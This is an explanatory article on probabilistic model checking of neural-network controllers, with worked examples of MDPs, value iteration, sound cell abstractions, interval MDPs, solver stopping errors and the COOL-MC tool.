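# Probabilistic model checking of neural-network controllers: state abstraction and the limits of enumeration

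## How a controller and its surroundings become a model that can be checked

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to reach some outcome, usually a bad one. An engineer writes the system down as a finite mathematical model and states the outcome in a formal language. A program then goes through every state of the model and returns a probability. The randomness may come from faulty hardware, an unpredictable environment, or a protocol that makes random choices by design. Researchers have begun to apply the method to neural networks that control systems such as an aircraft or a cart balancing a pole.

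A neural network is a long list of numerical weights, and its surroundings are mostly continuous quantities, so someone has to build a finite list of states to represent them. They can list discrete states, unfold every possible course of events from one starting point, or group states into regions. The resulting probability describes the model they built, and anyone who wants to rely on it also needs to know whether it bounds the failure probability of the actual machine.

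*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers simulation methods that run a controller many times and count the crashes, and others that search for the disturbances most likely to cause a failure. These methods are good for finding failures, but a clean record is weak evidence against rare ones. A controller that crashes once in a million runs has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 random test runs without a crash. After 10,000 clean runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Even that assumes the test runs are a fair sample of what the controller will meet. If nobody knows the odds of what another driver will do, there is no distribution to sample from. Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, gives this mixture of chance and free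 choice as a case where exhaustive analysis can be preferable to simulation, since it can find odd corner cases or prove that the model has none.

### States, actions and policies

PRISM's *Robot navigation*, a tutorial for one of the main model checkers, has an example small enough to work by hand. A robot moves on a grid three squares wide and two high. Squares 0, 1 and 2 form the top row, squares 3, 4 and 5 the bottom row. The robot starts in square 0, and square 1 is a hazard. Its moves do not always come off:

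| Square | Action | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | east | 1 with probability 0.6, still 0 with 0.4 |
| 0 (start) | south | 3 with 0.5, 4 with 0.4, 1 with 0.1 |
| 1 (hazard) | east | 2 |
| 1 (hazard) | south | 4 with 0.5, 2 with 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | none | stuck there for good |
| 4 | east | 5 |
| 4 | west | 3 with 0.6, still 4 with 0.4 |
| 5 | north | 2 with 0.9, still 5 with 0.1 |
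| 5 | west | 4 |

A state is everything about the agent and its environment that the model needs to determine what can happen next. Here that is only the robot's square, so there are six states. The table is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each state offers some actions, and each action leads to next states with known probabilities (here 0.6 and 0.4). The model doesn't assign probabilities to the choice between actions, such as east or south.

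A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A neural network can serve as a policy, and building the model requires only the action it outputs in each state, not its weights. Once the policy has fixed every choice, only states and the probabilities of moving between them remain. These form the induced Markov chain. If the network outputs "south" in square 0, the robot lands on the hazard with probability 0.1. Otherwise it lands in square 3 or 4, and no route leads from there back to square 1, so its probability of ever failing is 0.1. If the network outputs "east" in square 0, the robot keeps trying to move east until it succeeds, so it is certain to hit the hazard eventually.

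### From a query to a number

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)*, describe two programs, PRISM and Storm, as the prevailing tools for this kind of work. Both accept models in PRISM's small modelling language. The first row of the table, for example, becomes one line:

`[east] s=0 -> 0.6 : (s'=1) + 0.4 : (s'=0);`

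If the robot is in square 0 and goes east, its new square is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The engineer also attaches labels to states, such as "hazard" to square 1, and then writes a query in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The maximum probability of reaching a crash within 20 steps is

`Pmax=? [ F<=20 "crash" ]`

where F stands for "eventually" and `<=20` sets the horizon, the number of steps over which the query runs. Without it the query is unbounded. "Maximum" means the maximum over all policies, as PRISM's *The P operator* explains, and `Pmin` gives the minimum.

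To compute the answer, the program usually works backwards by value iteration. Write xₖ(s) for the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. If s is unsafe, xₖ(s) is 1 for every k. For every other state,

x₀(s) = 0

xₖ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. In words: for each action, average the previous round's values over the places where the action might lead, then keep the largest average.

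On the robot's grid, x₀ is 1 in the hazard square and 0 in the other five. In the first iteration, going east from square 0 gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and going south gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. x₁ of square 0 is the larger value, 0.6. In the second iteration, east gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 and south still gives 0.1, so the value rises to 0.84. Squares from which the robot cannot reach the hazard stay at 0. After k iterations, the value in square 0 is 1 − 0.4ᵏ, which is 1 to seven decimal places after 20 iterations.

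So the maximum failure probability over all policies is practically 1, while the network that goes south fails one time in ten. Both numbers are correct, but the first describes the worst possible policy, and we can learn almost nothing about the network from it. We therefore have to build the network's choices into the model before running the query. In the resulting model, called the induced Markov chain, each state has only one action, so the recursion no longer includes a maximum.

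*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The best possible policy wins with probability 0.63. Under that policy, the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77, whereas a policy chosen only to maximize that probability would reach 0.91.

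A query with a horizon of 20 steps is finished after 20 iterations, but a horizon complicates the policies. Suppose the robot is in square 4 and should reach square 2 or 3 while avoiding the hazard. With one step left, its best move is west, which succeeds with probability 0.6. With two steps left, it should go east to square 5 and then north, which succeeds with probability 0.9, while trying west twice gives only 0.84. The best policy therefore depends on the number of steps left, and a network that reads only the current square doesn't have that information. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that policies without memory are enough for unbounded queries about reaching a state.

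For unbounded queries, the model checker has to decide when to stop iterating. The values gradually approach the answer, and by default PRISM stops once no value changes by more than about one part in a million between rounds, according to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*. Since the values start at 0 and rise, stopping too early understates the probability of failure. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision setting to 0.1, the chance of winning the orchard game came out as 0.58 instead of 0.63. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues write in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that for years implementations used a naive stopping rule that could return arbitrarily wrong results. Newer variants approach the answer from both above and below, so the user can see the remaining gap between the upper and lower values.

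### A second vehicle

The grid may also contain another vehicle with its own driver. If the driver turns left one time in five and otherwise goes straight, these probabilities are added to the model, which is still an MDP. If nobody knows how the driver behaves, the driver becomes a second player and the model becomes a stochastic game, which is an MDP in which two or more players with their own goals make the choices.

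In the simplest version, the players take turns, and each state belongs to whoever moves next. Value iteration then works almost unchanged. For a crash query against a hostile driver, it takes the minimum over actions in the controller's states and the maximum in the driver's. When both players move at once, neither can react to the other, and the best policy may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. Parker explains that the program must then solve a small table of payoffs at every state in every iteration, with rows for one player's actions and columns for the other's. Players can also have separate goals without being opponents, such as two pilots who both want to avoid a collision but differ about fuel. The analyst then looks for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither pilot would gain by changing only their own.

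Once a trained network fixes one vehicle's moves, only the other vehicle's choices remain, and the game becomes an MDP again. `Pmax` is then the highest crash probability that the other vehicle could cause against this particular network.

### Histories and situations

A program can store such a game in two ways, which differ greatly in size. One is the game tree, which records every possible history of moves and chance events from one starting state up to a fixed number of steps. If each of two vehicles can move in one of four directions or stay put, there are 25 joint moves per step and 25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, histories in ten steps, before chance events multiply them. If a network fixes one vehicle's moves, 5¹⁰ histories remain, or about 9.8 million, which an ordinary computer can handle.

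The other way is to build a state graph, which merges identical situations. A vehicle that goes north and then east ends up in the same square as one that goes east and then north, and the two histories have the same future from there. On a 10 × 10 grid each vehicle has 100 possible squares, so two vehicles have only 10,000 joint positions, however long the game lasts. Ten iterations over 10,000 states with 25 joint moves each take 2.5 million small calculations. Doubling the horizon to 20 steps doubles that work, but it squares the size of the tree, to about 9 × 10²⁷ histories.

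Two situations can be merged into one state only if they have the same future, so the state must include everything that affects that future, including the policy's inputs. If the vehicles have five possible speeds each, the 10,000 joint positions become 250,000 joint states. If the network also takes its own last move as an input, the state must include that move too. Volk and colleagues make the person who builds the model responsible for ensuring that the test for whether two states are equal uses all the information needed to tell them apart. Their software starts from the initial state, adds the successors of each action, skips any state it has already found and stops when there are no new states to add. It finds about 22,500 states in the full orchard game.

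The number of states multiplies with every added component, a problem called state-space explosion. Lecture slides from PRISM (2011) give the general rule that n components with m states each can produce up to mⁿ states. On the 10 × 10 grid, a third vehicle raises the count from 10,000 to a million, and a fourth raises it to 100 million. Li and colleagues use the example of N professors answering a scheduling poll, each in one of three conditions, which gives 3ᴺ states. Their tool runs the computation on graphics processors and is much faster than Storm on this problem, but they say the growth is still exponential.

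PRISM and Storm can exploit regularity in a model by storing it as a decision diagram, a compressed form that keeps repeated parts only once. For the orchard game, a diagram of 946 nodes replaces nearly 45,000 separate transitions. Storm can also merge states that behave identically, which removes 95% of the game's states. This merging is a mild form of abstraction, where one abstract state stands for many real ones.

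### Continuous quantities

Histories can be merged only if they reach exactly the same state, which seldom happens with continuous quantities. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second that speeds up by 1 metre per second over one second, then slows down by the same amount over the next, covers 21 metres. If it slows down first and then speeds up, it covers 19. Its final speed is the same in both cases but its position is not, so the two histories lead to different states. Each further step splits the histories again, and the state graph grows nearly as fast as the tree. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) computes equilibria for games with continuous environments on the unfolded tree, from one fixed starting state and over a limited number of steps, and reports that this scales poorly.

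The obvious remedy is to round each variable to one of a limited set of values. PRISM's language more or less forces this, because outside its real-time models a variable is either true or false or an integer, normally within a fixed range. Suppose a model has two vehicles, each with two position coordinates and a speed, and the engineer allows 50 values for each of the six variables. The model then has 50⁶ states, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. According to the PRISM documentation, users can expect to handle 10⁷ to 10⁸ states on a typical PC with the default settings. PRISM has analysed models of 10¹⁰ or even 10¹¹ states with decision diagrams, but PRISM's *Computation engines* says that these work well on structured, regular models and often badly on models with many distinct probabilities. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network's choices to be regular in that way. Without compression,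 storing one eight-byte number per state takes 125 gigabytes, and filling in the network's choices takes about 16 billion runs of the network.

A coarser grid with ten values per variable has a million states, which is easy to check, but on a one-kilometre road it places the vehicle only to the nearest hundred metres or so. At either resolution, the model omits the states between grid points, where a real vehicle almost always is.

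## When a result about a discretised model holds for the real controller

A grid of points can lead to a wrong conclusion even if the model checker works perfectly. For example, a vehicle drives towards a wall. Its only state variable is d, its distance to the wall in metres, which a neural network takes as input at every step. If d is below 2.6, the network stops the vehicle permanently. Otherwise the vehicle advances 2 metres with probability 0.9, or 3 metres with probability 0.1 because the brakes sometimes slip. The vehicle has crashed if d is below 0.

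This example can be solved by hand. From d = 2.8 the vehicle advances. A 2-metre move leaves it at 0.8, where it stops, and a 3-metre move takes it into the wall, so it crashes with probability 0.1. The same holds for every start from 2.6 up to 3. From 3 metres or slightly more, even the longer move ends short of the wall. A vehicle that starts further back can crash only if it first lands between 2.6 and 3.

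### Midpoints

Suppose an engineer divides the road into cells one metre long and represents each cell by its midpoint (0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on). They run the network on each midpoint and enter its choice in the model. At 2.5 the network stops. From 3.5 the vehicle moves to 1.5 or 0.5, from 4.5 to 2.5 or 1.5, and from 5.5 to 3.5 or 2.5. None of these routes leads to a crash, so the checker returns a failure probability of 0 for every start below 6. This is correct for the midpoints, but a real vehicle that starts at 2.8 crashes one time in ten.

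A finer grid would help here, because with cells of 0.1 metres the midpoint 2.65 falls inside the dangerous strip. But if the network's threshold were 2.96 instead of 2.6, the strip would run from 2.96 to 3 and fit between the midpoints 2.95 and 3.05, so the checker would return 0 again. We cannot tell from an answer of 0 alone whether the controller is safe or the grid has missed the strip.

A model made of points can still support a guarantee if someone proves a bound on its error. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) mentions earlier work that calculates how fine a grid must be from properties such as Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a quantity can change. The resulting grids are often very fine and take a lot of computation. This method fails for the wall example because the failure probability jumps from 0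 to 0.1 at d = 2.6, and a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant. A network that chooses between separate actions can cause such a jump wherever its choice changes. Badings (2025), in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, calls the error from simply discretising a continuous system unacceptable in safety-critical settings.

### Regions

The engineer can keep the same cells but let each one stand for every distance inside it. The cell from 2 up to (but not including) 3, or [2, 3) for short, then has no single action, because the network stops at 2.3 and advances at 2.8. The model has to offer both possibilities, and an imaginary adversary picks the worse one:

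- **[2, 3):** If the vehicle stops, it stays in the cell. If it advances, it must have been between 2.6 and 3, so it ends up in [0, 1) with probability 0.9 and in the wall with probability 0.1. The worst case is 0.1.
- **[3, 4):** The vehicle moves to [1, 2) or [0, 1) and stops there. The result is 0.
- **[4, 5):** It moves to [2, 3) with probability 0.9 and to [1, 2) with probability 0.1. The result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
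- **[5, 6):** It moves to [3, 4) with probability 0.9 and to [2, 3) with probability 0.1. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The model with the adversary is an MDP, and `Pmax` computes these numbers. The network's decisions are already in the model, so the maximum ranges over the places in the cell where the vehicle might be, not over all policies as it did on the robot's grid. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, number the adversary's options instead of naming them after actions, so that nobody confuses them with the controller's choices.

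Both models are abstractions, with the cells as abstract states. The second is also an over-approximation because it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. This makes the method sound, so its "safe" verdicts and upper bounds always hold for the system it describes. A sound method may still fail to recognise a safe system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it also confirms every true property. The region model of the wall is not complete, because its upper bound on the crash probability for a vehicle at 4.2 metres is 0.09, which is too high to confirm that the probability is below 0.05, although the real probability is 0.

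### Why the maximum is an upper bound

The argument needs two conditions. First, a cell that contains any unsafe state must count as unsafe. Second, for every real state s in a cell c, one of the options in c must match the system's behaviour from s. If the system moves from s to s′ with some probability, the matching option must lead to a cell containing s′ with the same probability.

Let pₖ(s) be the real probability of failing within k steps from state s, and let xₖ(c) be the maximum probability of failing within k steps from cell c of the abstraction. The claim is that pₖ(s) ≤ xₖ(c) for every state s in c.

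With no steps left, pₖ(s) is 1 if s is already unsafe and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, the first condition makes xₖ(c) equal to 1 as well, so the claim holds for k = 0. Now suppose it holds for k − 1 steps, and take a cell c that does not count as unsafe. From a state s in c, the real system moves to states s₁, s₂, … with probabilities q₁, q₂, …. By the second condition, some option in c leads with the same probabilities to cells c₁, c₂, … that contain those states. Then

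pₖ(s) = Σ qᵢ · pₖ₋₁(sᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ · xₖ₋₁(cᵢ) ≤ xₖ(c)

The first inequality is the claim for k − 1 steps, applied to each successor. The second holds because the matching option is one of those over which the adversary maximises. So if the claim holds for one horizon, it holds for the next. It also extends to unbounded queries, because pₖ(s) rises towards the full failure probability as k grows and never exceeds the unbounded maximum for c.

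The midpoint model does not meet the second condition, because its only option in [2, 3) is to stop, which does not match what happens from 2.8.

Bacci and Parker prove the finite-horizon version for neural-network controllers. Their system consists of the network, a model of the environment that they assume is known, and a description of faults, such as an action that sometimes fails to execute or executes twice. They need cells because they want a guarantee for an infinite set of starting states. They point out that a single known starting state would not require an abstraction, because only finitely many states can follow it within k steps.

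A high bound does not prove that the controller is dangerous. Suppose a regulator accepts starting positions whose failure probability is below 0.05. With one-metre cells, the analysis certifies 4 of the first 6 metres, all but [2, 3) and [4, 5). But 5.2 metres actually qualify, because only the strips from 2.6 to 3 and from 4.6 to 5 exceed the limit.

### Larger and smaller cells

Using cells of width 2 reduces the computation but gives the adversary more freedom. From [2, 4), a 3-metre move may end in the wall, so the bound for the whole cell is 0.1. From [4, 6), a 2-metre move always leads to [2, 4). A 3-metre move leads to [0, 2) or [2, 4) depending on the exact start, and the adversary picks [2, 4). The bound for [4, 6) is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which is sound but looser than before.

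In the extreme case, one cell covers every distance from 0 upwards. At each step the adversary can place the vehicle at 2.8 metres, where it crashes with probability 0.1. If the vehicle survives, it has stopped at 0.8 metres, but the model records only that it is still in the cell, so the adversary can place it at 2.8 metres again. The upper bound on the crash probability is therefore 1 − 0.9ᵏ after k steps, or about 0.65 after ten. The unbounded query returns 1, which is a valid bound for any controller because no probability exceeds 1.

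Splitting a cell works in the opposite direction, and the best place to split is where the network changes its mind. If the engineer divides [2, 3) at 2.6, the vehicle always stops in the left part and always advances in the right part. The bounds become 0 and 0.1, which are the exact values. The cell [4, 5) still leads to both parts, so its bound stays at 0.09 until the engineer splits it too, at 4.6. A third split, at 5.6, makes every bound below 6 metres exact:

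| Start (m) | Real probability | Midpoints | Cells of width 1 | Cells of width 2 | After the three splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2.6 to 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 to 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4.6 to 5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 5 to 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5.6 to 6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

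Splitting abstract states to make an abstraction more precise is called refinement. Three well-placed splits help more here than halving every cell, which would leave 2.6 inside the cell [2.5, 3). In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes the same cycle in general: building an abstraction with a proven relation to the original model, checking it, and refining it if the answer is too imprecise. According to Abate, this is hard to scale because algorithms either take a long time to find a small abstraction or quickly produce a very large one.

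### Intervals of probability

The adversary has few options in the wall example because the vehicle can move by only two distances. If the brakes could slip by any amount, every point in a cell would have slightly different chances of reaching each neighbouring cell, and the model would need infinitely many options. The usual remedy is to store only a lower and an upper bound on each probability.

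When the cells are 2 metres wide, the probability of moving from [4, 6) to [2, 4) depends on where in the cell the vehicle starts. It is 0.9 from 4.5 metres and 1 from 5.5 metres. For the cell as a whole, the probability of moving to [2, 4) is therefore between 0.9 and 1, and that of moving to [0, 2) is between 0 and 0.1. An interval MDP is an MDP with such intervals in place of exact probabilities. For a neural network, computing the intervals also requires finding which actions it can choose in each cell.

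Badings gives the formal definition. For each state s and action a, the model contains every probability distribution μ over next states that satisfies

lower(s, a, s′) ≤ μ(s′) ≤ upper(s, a, s′) for every s′, with Σ μ(s′) = 1

An adversary, which this literature calls "nature", picks one of these distributions at each step. The worst-case failure probability for a state that is not unsafe follows the recursion

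xₖ(s) = max over actions a of [ max over allowed μ of Σ μ(s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′) ]

If the network has already fixed the action, only the inner maximum over distributions remains. The worst distribution is easy to find, even though there are infinitely many. The procedure first gives every next state its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability to the states in descending order of failure value, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next.

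Suppose the probability of a brake slip, which causes the 3-metre move, is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.2. The 2-metre move then has a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. With one-metre cells, the worst case from [2, 3) is a slip probability of 0.2, so the value of that cell is 0.2. From [4, 5), the vehicle moves to [2, 3), with value 0.2, or to [1, 2), with value 0. The lower bounds on these moves are 0.8 and 0.05, and the worst case assigns the remaining 0.15 to [2, 3) because it has the higher value. The value of [4, 5) is therefore 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.19.

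That number is higher than any real vehicle could produce if its brakes have one fixed slip probability p. From 4.7 metres, such a vehicle crashes with probability (1 − p) × p, which is at most 0.16 for p in the given range. Nature reaches 0.19 by choosing a low p at the first step and a high p at the second. Badings notes that the literature usually lets nature choose independently for every state and action, because most of these problems become NP-hard otherwise. The bound is still sound, because nature could also choose the same p at every step.

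Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum in the same computation gives a lower bound, and the real probability lies between the two bounds. PRISM and Storm can both solve interval MDPs. The gap between the bounds depends on the intervals the engineer supplies. *Specification-guided Verification* points out that setting every interval to [0, 1] is sound for any system but excludes no transition probabilities.

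### From the mathematical vehicle to the real one

The proof connects the abstraction to a mathematical description of the vehicle. If that description is wrong, the bound may not hold for the real vehicle, even if the cells are sound.

The deployed network may differ from the one that was verified. Most verifiers analyse a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the real-number network need not hold for the deployed one, and they built networks for which every verifier they tested gave wrong results. In the wall example, a rounding error that moved the threshold from 2.6 to 2.59 would put a small dangerous strip inside a cell with a bound of 0.

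The guarantee also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If they are estimated from data, the guarantee is at best as reliable as those estimates. For example, if the brakes actually slip 15% of the time, a vehicle at 2.8 metres crashes with probability 0.15, and the computed bound of 0.1 is false.

The bound may also fail to hold if the engineer left something out of the environment model. On a wet road, the vehicle might sometimes slide 4 metres and crash from 3.5 metres, where the bound is 0. Similarly, if the sensor reads 2.8 metres when the true distance is 2.5, the network moves the vehicle forward from a position where it is safely stopped in the split model.

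The result also holds only up to the query's horizon. From [4, 5), the vehicle cannot crash in one step, so a query with a horizon of 1 returns a crash probability of 0, while a horizon of 2 gives 0.09. Both answers are correct for their horizons. A sound bound over 20 steps does not cover the 21st, and a controller that runs all day takes far more than 20 steps.

### When the solver stops too early

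The remaining source of error is the computation. For unbounded queries, value iteration that stops too early understates the failure probability, and the error can be very large.

Suppose a parked vehicle has a worn brake. At each step, it rolls into the wall with probability 10⁻⁷, the brake locks permanently with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise nothing changes. Crashing and locking are equally likely, so the vehicle eventually crashes with probability 0.5. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 for this probability and reaches 10⁻⁷ after the first round. If the program stops as soon as no value changes by more than 10⁻⁶, it stops after that round and reports a crash probability of 10⁻⁷.

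Real tools have made errors of this kind. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP with the precision set to 10⁻⁶. Both returned 0.7248, but the correct answer is 0.75. Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a harder case, in which the minimum and maximum probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Standard value iteration in Storm and another checker, mcsta, returned 0.247 for the minimum and 0.500 for the maximum. On larger versions of the same model, every floating-point implementation they tried eventually gave wrong results, including those that used a different type of algorithm. Storm's exact-arithmetic engine gave correct results but took longer.

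Interval iteration solves the stopping problem by running the recursion twice, once rising from 0 in all undecided states and once falling from 1. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program can stop once the gap is small enough. For the worn brake, the first round gives a lower value of 10⁻⁷ and an upper value of 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the gap is still almost 1 and the program continues. Closing the gap can be slow. For the worn brake, it falls below one in a million only after about 70 million rounds, and the small example from Quatmann and Katoen took roughly 300,000. But the upper value is a valid bound after every round, so a user who stops early still has a sound, if loose, result.

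The model must be changed before the upper run. In the cell [2, 3), the adversary may let the vehicle stop, which keeps it in the same cell. If the cell's upper value starts at 1, the option to stop is also worth 1, so the maximum stays at 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that on general MDPs the upper values often give only this trivial bound. The standard fix is to find every group of states in which the adversary can keep the system forever, and to merge each group into one state that has only the options that can leave the group. For [2, 3), only the option to advance remains, and the upper value drops to 0.1.

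Quatmann and Katoen developed an alternative to interval iteration that also tracks the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. With the worn brake, half of the cases decided in the first step are crashes, and the undecided vehicles face the same odds again, so the method gives 0.5 after one round. In larger models, the odds differ between undecided states, and the method uses the lowest and highest odds as bounds. On their benchmarks, it was about 20% faster on average.

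People can make mistakes when they write down or program a sound algorithm. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report that the published pseudocode of one sound method had a subtle omission that showed up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. They wrote a version of interval iteration with a computer-checked proof that covers everything from the mathematics to the low-level code, including rounding. It is about as fast as the leading unverified tools. The proof removes one source of doubt about the computed result, but it takes the MDP as given.

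### Is a realistic model possible?

Some roboticists doubt that anyone can supply a good enough MDP. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write that assuming a faithful discrete model of the environment is "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". They add that discrete abstractions tend to explode in size, so methods that rely on them have attracted less attention.

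A discrete model can give correct bounds if it is an over-approximation. The one-metre cells represent the road crudely, but they include everything the mathematical model of the vehicle can do, so their bounds are correct.

The environment is harder to deal with, but every closed-loop proof, meaning a proof about the controller and its surroundings together, has to assume something about those surroundings. The survey says that set-propagation methods, which compute a region containing every state the robot could reach, depend on highly accurate models of the system. It says that certificate functions do not need an explicit model. A certificate is a function on the states whose properties prove safety, for example a function that stays below zero on every possible path and is above zero wherever there is a crash. But the survey also says that when a network learns such a function from a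 finite number of recorded paths, the required properties are not guaranteed to hold everywhere. Abate closes that gap with a solver that checks them across the whole state space, but the solver uses full knowledge of the model, so a method can do without a model only by giving up part of the proof.

An engineer who is unsure about the environment can include some of that uncertainty in an over-approximation. If the longer move might be anything from 3 to 3.4 metres, the vehicle can now hit the wall from [3, 4), and the bound for that cell rises from 0 to 0.1. This weaker bound holds for more vehicles. The method covers only the uncertainties the engineer has thought of, and each one loosens the bound or requires more cells.

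The objection about size is stronger, because none of this stops the number of cells from multiplying with each added variable. Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to accept somewhat weaker guarantees so that they can handle larger systems and rely on weaker assumptions. They think the most feasible option for long tasks in uncertain surroundings is a probabilistic guarantee that covers only a short period.

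## COOL-MC: listing every state a trained policy can reach

A model with 16 billion states is too large to check in full, but a trained controller may visit only a few thousand of them. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program of the same name that lists just those states. The program builds on Storm and is meant for policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards.

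The user supplies an MDP in PRISM's language, a trained network and a query. States and actions must be discrete, and the network's action must depend only on the current state.

### Building the chain state by state

COOL-MC never builds the whole MDP. It works as follows:

1. Start a list with the initial state.
2. Take a state off the list, run the network on it and read off the action.
3. Look up where this action can lead, and record those transitions with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
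4. Add each successor to the list unless it has appeared before.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty, then pass the finished chain to Storm.

Suppose the network on the robot's grid outputs "south" in square 0 and "west" in square 4. From square 0 the robot can reach squares 1, 3 and 4. Square 1 is the hazard, and reaching it determines the answer to the query, so the program doesn't explore beyond it. Square 3 is a dead end, and from square 4 the robot can only reach square 3 or stay where it is. The list of states to explore is now empty, and the chain has four states, which don't include squares 2 and 5. Storm then computes the failure probability of 0.1.

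Exploration stops where the query is settled, so the size of the chain depends on the query. In a later case study, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network to plan repairs for three bridges that share a budget. The chain for "some bridge fails" has 27,856 states. The chain for "some bridge falls into poor condition" has only 5,174, because exploration stops once a bridge reaches that condition.

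The program needs only the network's outputs, so the method works for any number of layers. If the network picks an action that the MDP does not allow, such as a repair that costs more than the remaining budget, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result describes the network together with this rule, so it applies to a real controller only if that controller follows the same rule.

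### Policies that randomise

Many networks output a probability for each action, and the controller draws one at random. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The chain then moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over all actions a. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines the two kinds of chance in the same way for quantum policies.

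If the robot in square 0 goes south with probability 0.9 and east with probability 0.1, it hits the hazard on the next step with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. It stays in square 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and then faces the same odds again. Its total failure probability is therefore 0.15 / 0.96, or about 0.156.

The 2022 version of COOL-MC took a shortcut and treated such a policy as if it always chose its likeliest action. For this robot, that gives 0.1. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, implemented the full formula and compared the two on simplified video games. The last column shows the maximum over all policies:

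| Query | Likeliest action only | Actual policy | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: a chicken gets across the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: a falling object hits the climber | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: a collision in under 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

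The shortcut makes no visible difference in two of the games, but in Crazy Climber it changes the computed probability of failure from 1 to 0. That query has no horizon, and we should expect the largest errors in such queries. A policy that makes a fatal move 1% of the time fails within 100 steps with probability 0.63, and eventually with probability 1. The shortcut misses this risk if the most likely action is safe in every state. It can also overstate the risk if the most likely action is the dangerous one, so it doesn't give a bound.

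The table also shows that the correct method doesn't reduce the number of states. In all three games, the randomising policy can reach every state of the MDP, because networks of this type usually give each action at least a tiny probability. The chain has fewer transitions than the MDP, but building it takes far longer because the program has to run the network on every state.

### How much smaller the chain is

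For policies that do not randomise, the savings range from enormous to almost nothing. These are results from the 2022 paper, obtained on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Full MDP: states | Full MDP: transitions | Chain: states | Chain: transitions | Time to build the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 14,760 | 89,506 | 130 | 377 | 0.3 s |
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 5 s |
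| Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 499,712 | 8,193 | 32,772 | 175 s |
| James Bond (video game) | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 s |
| Two moving obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 s |
| The same, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 s |
| The same, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 s |

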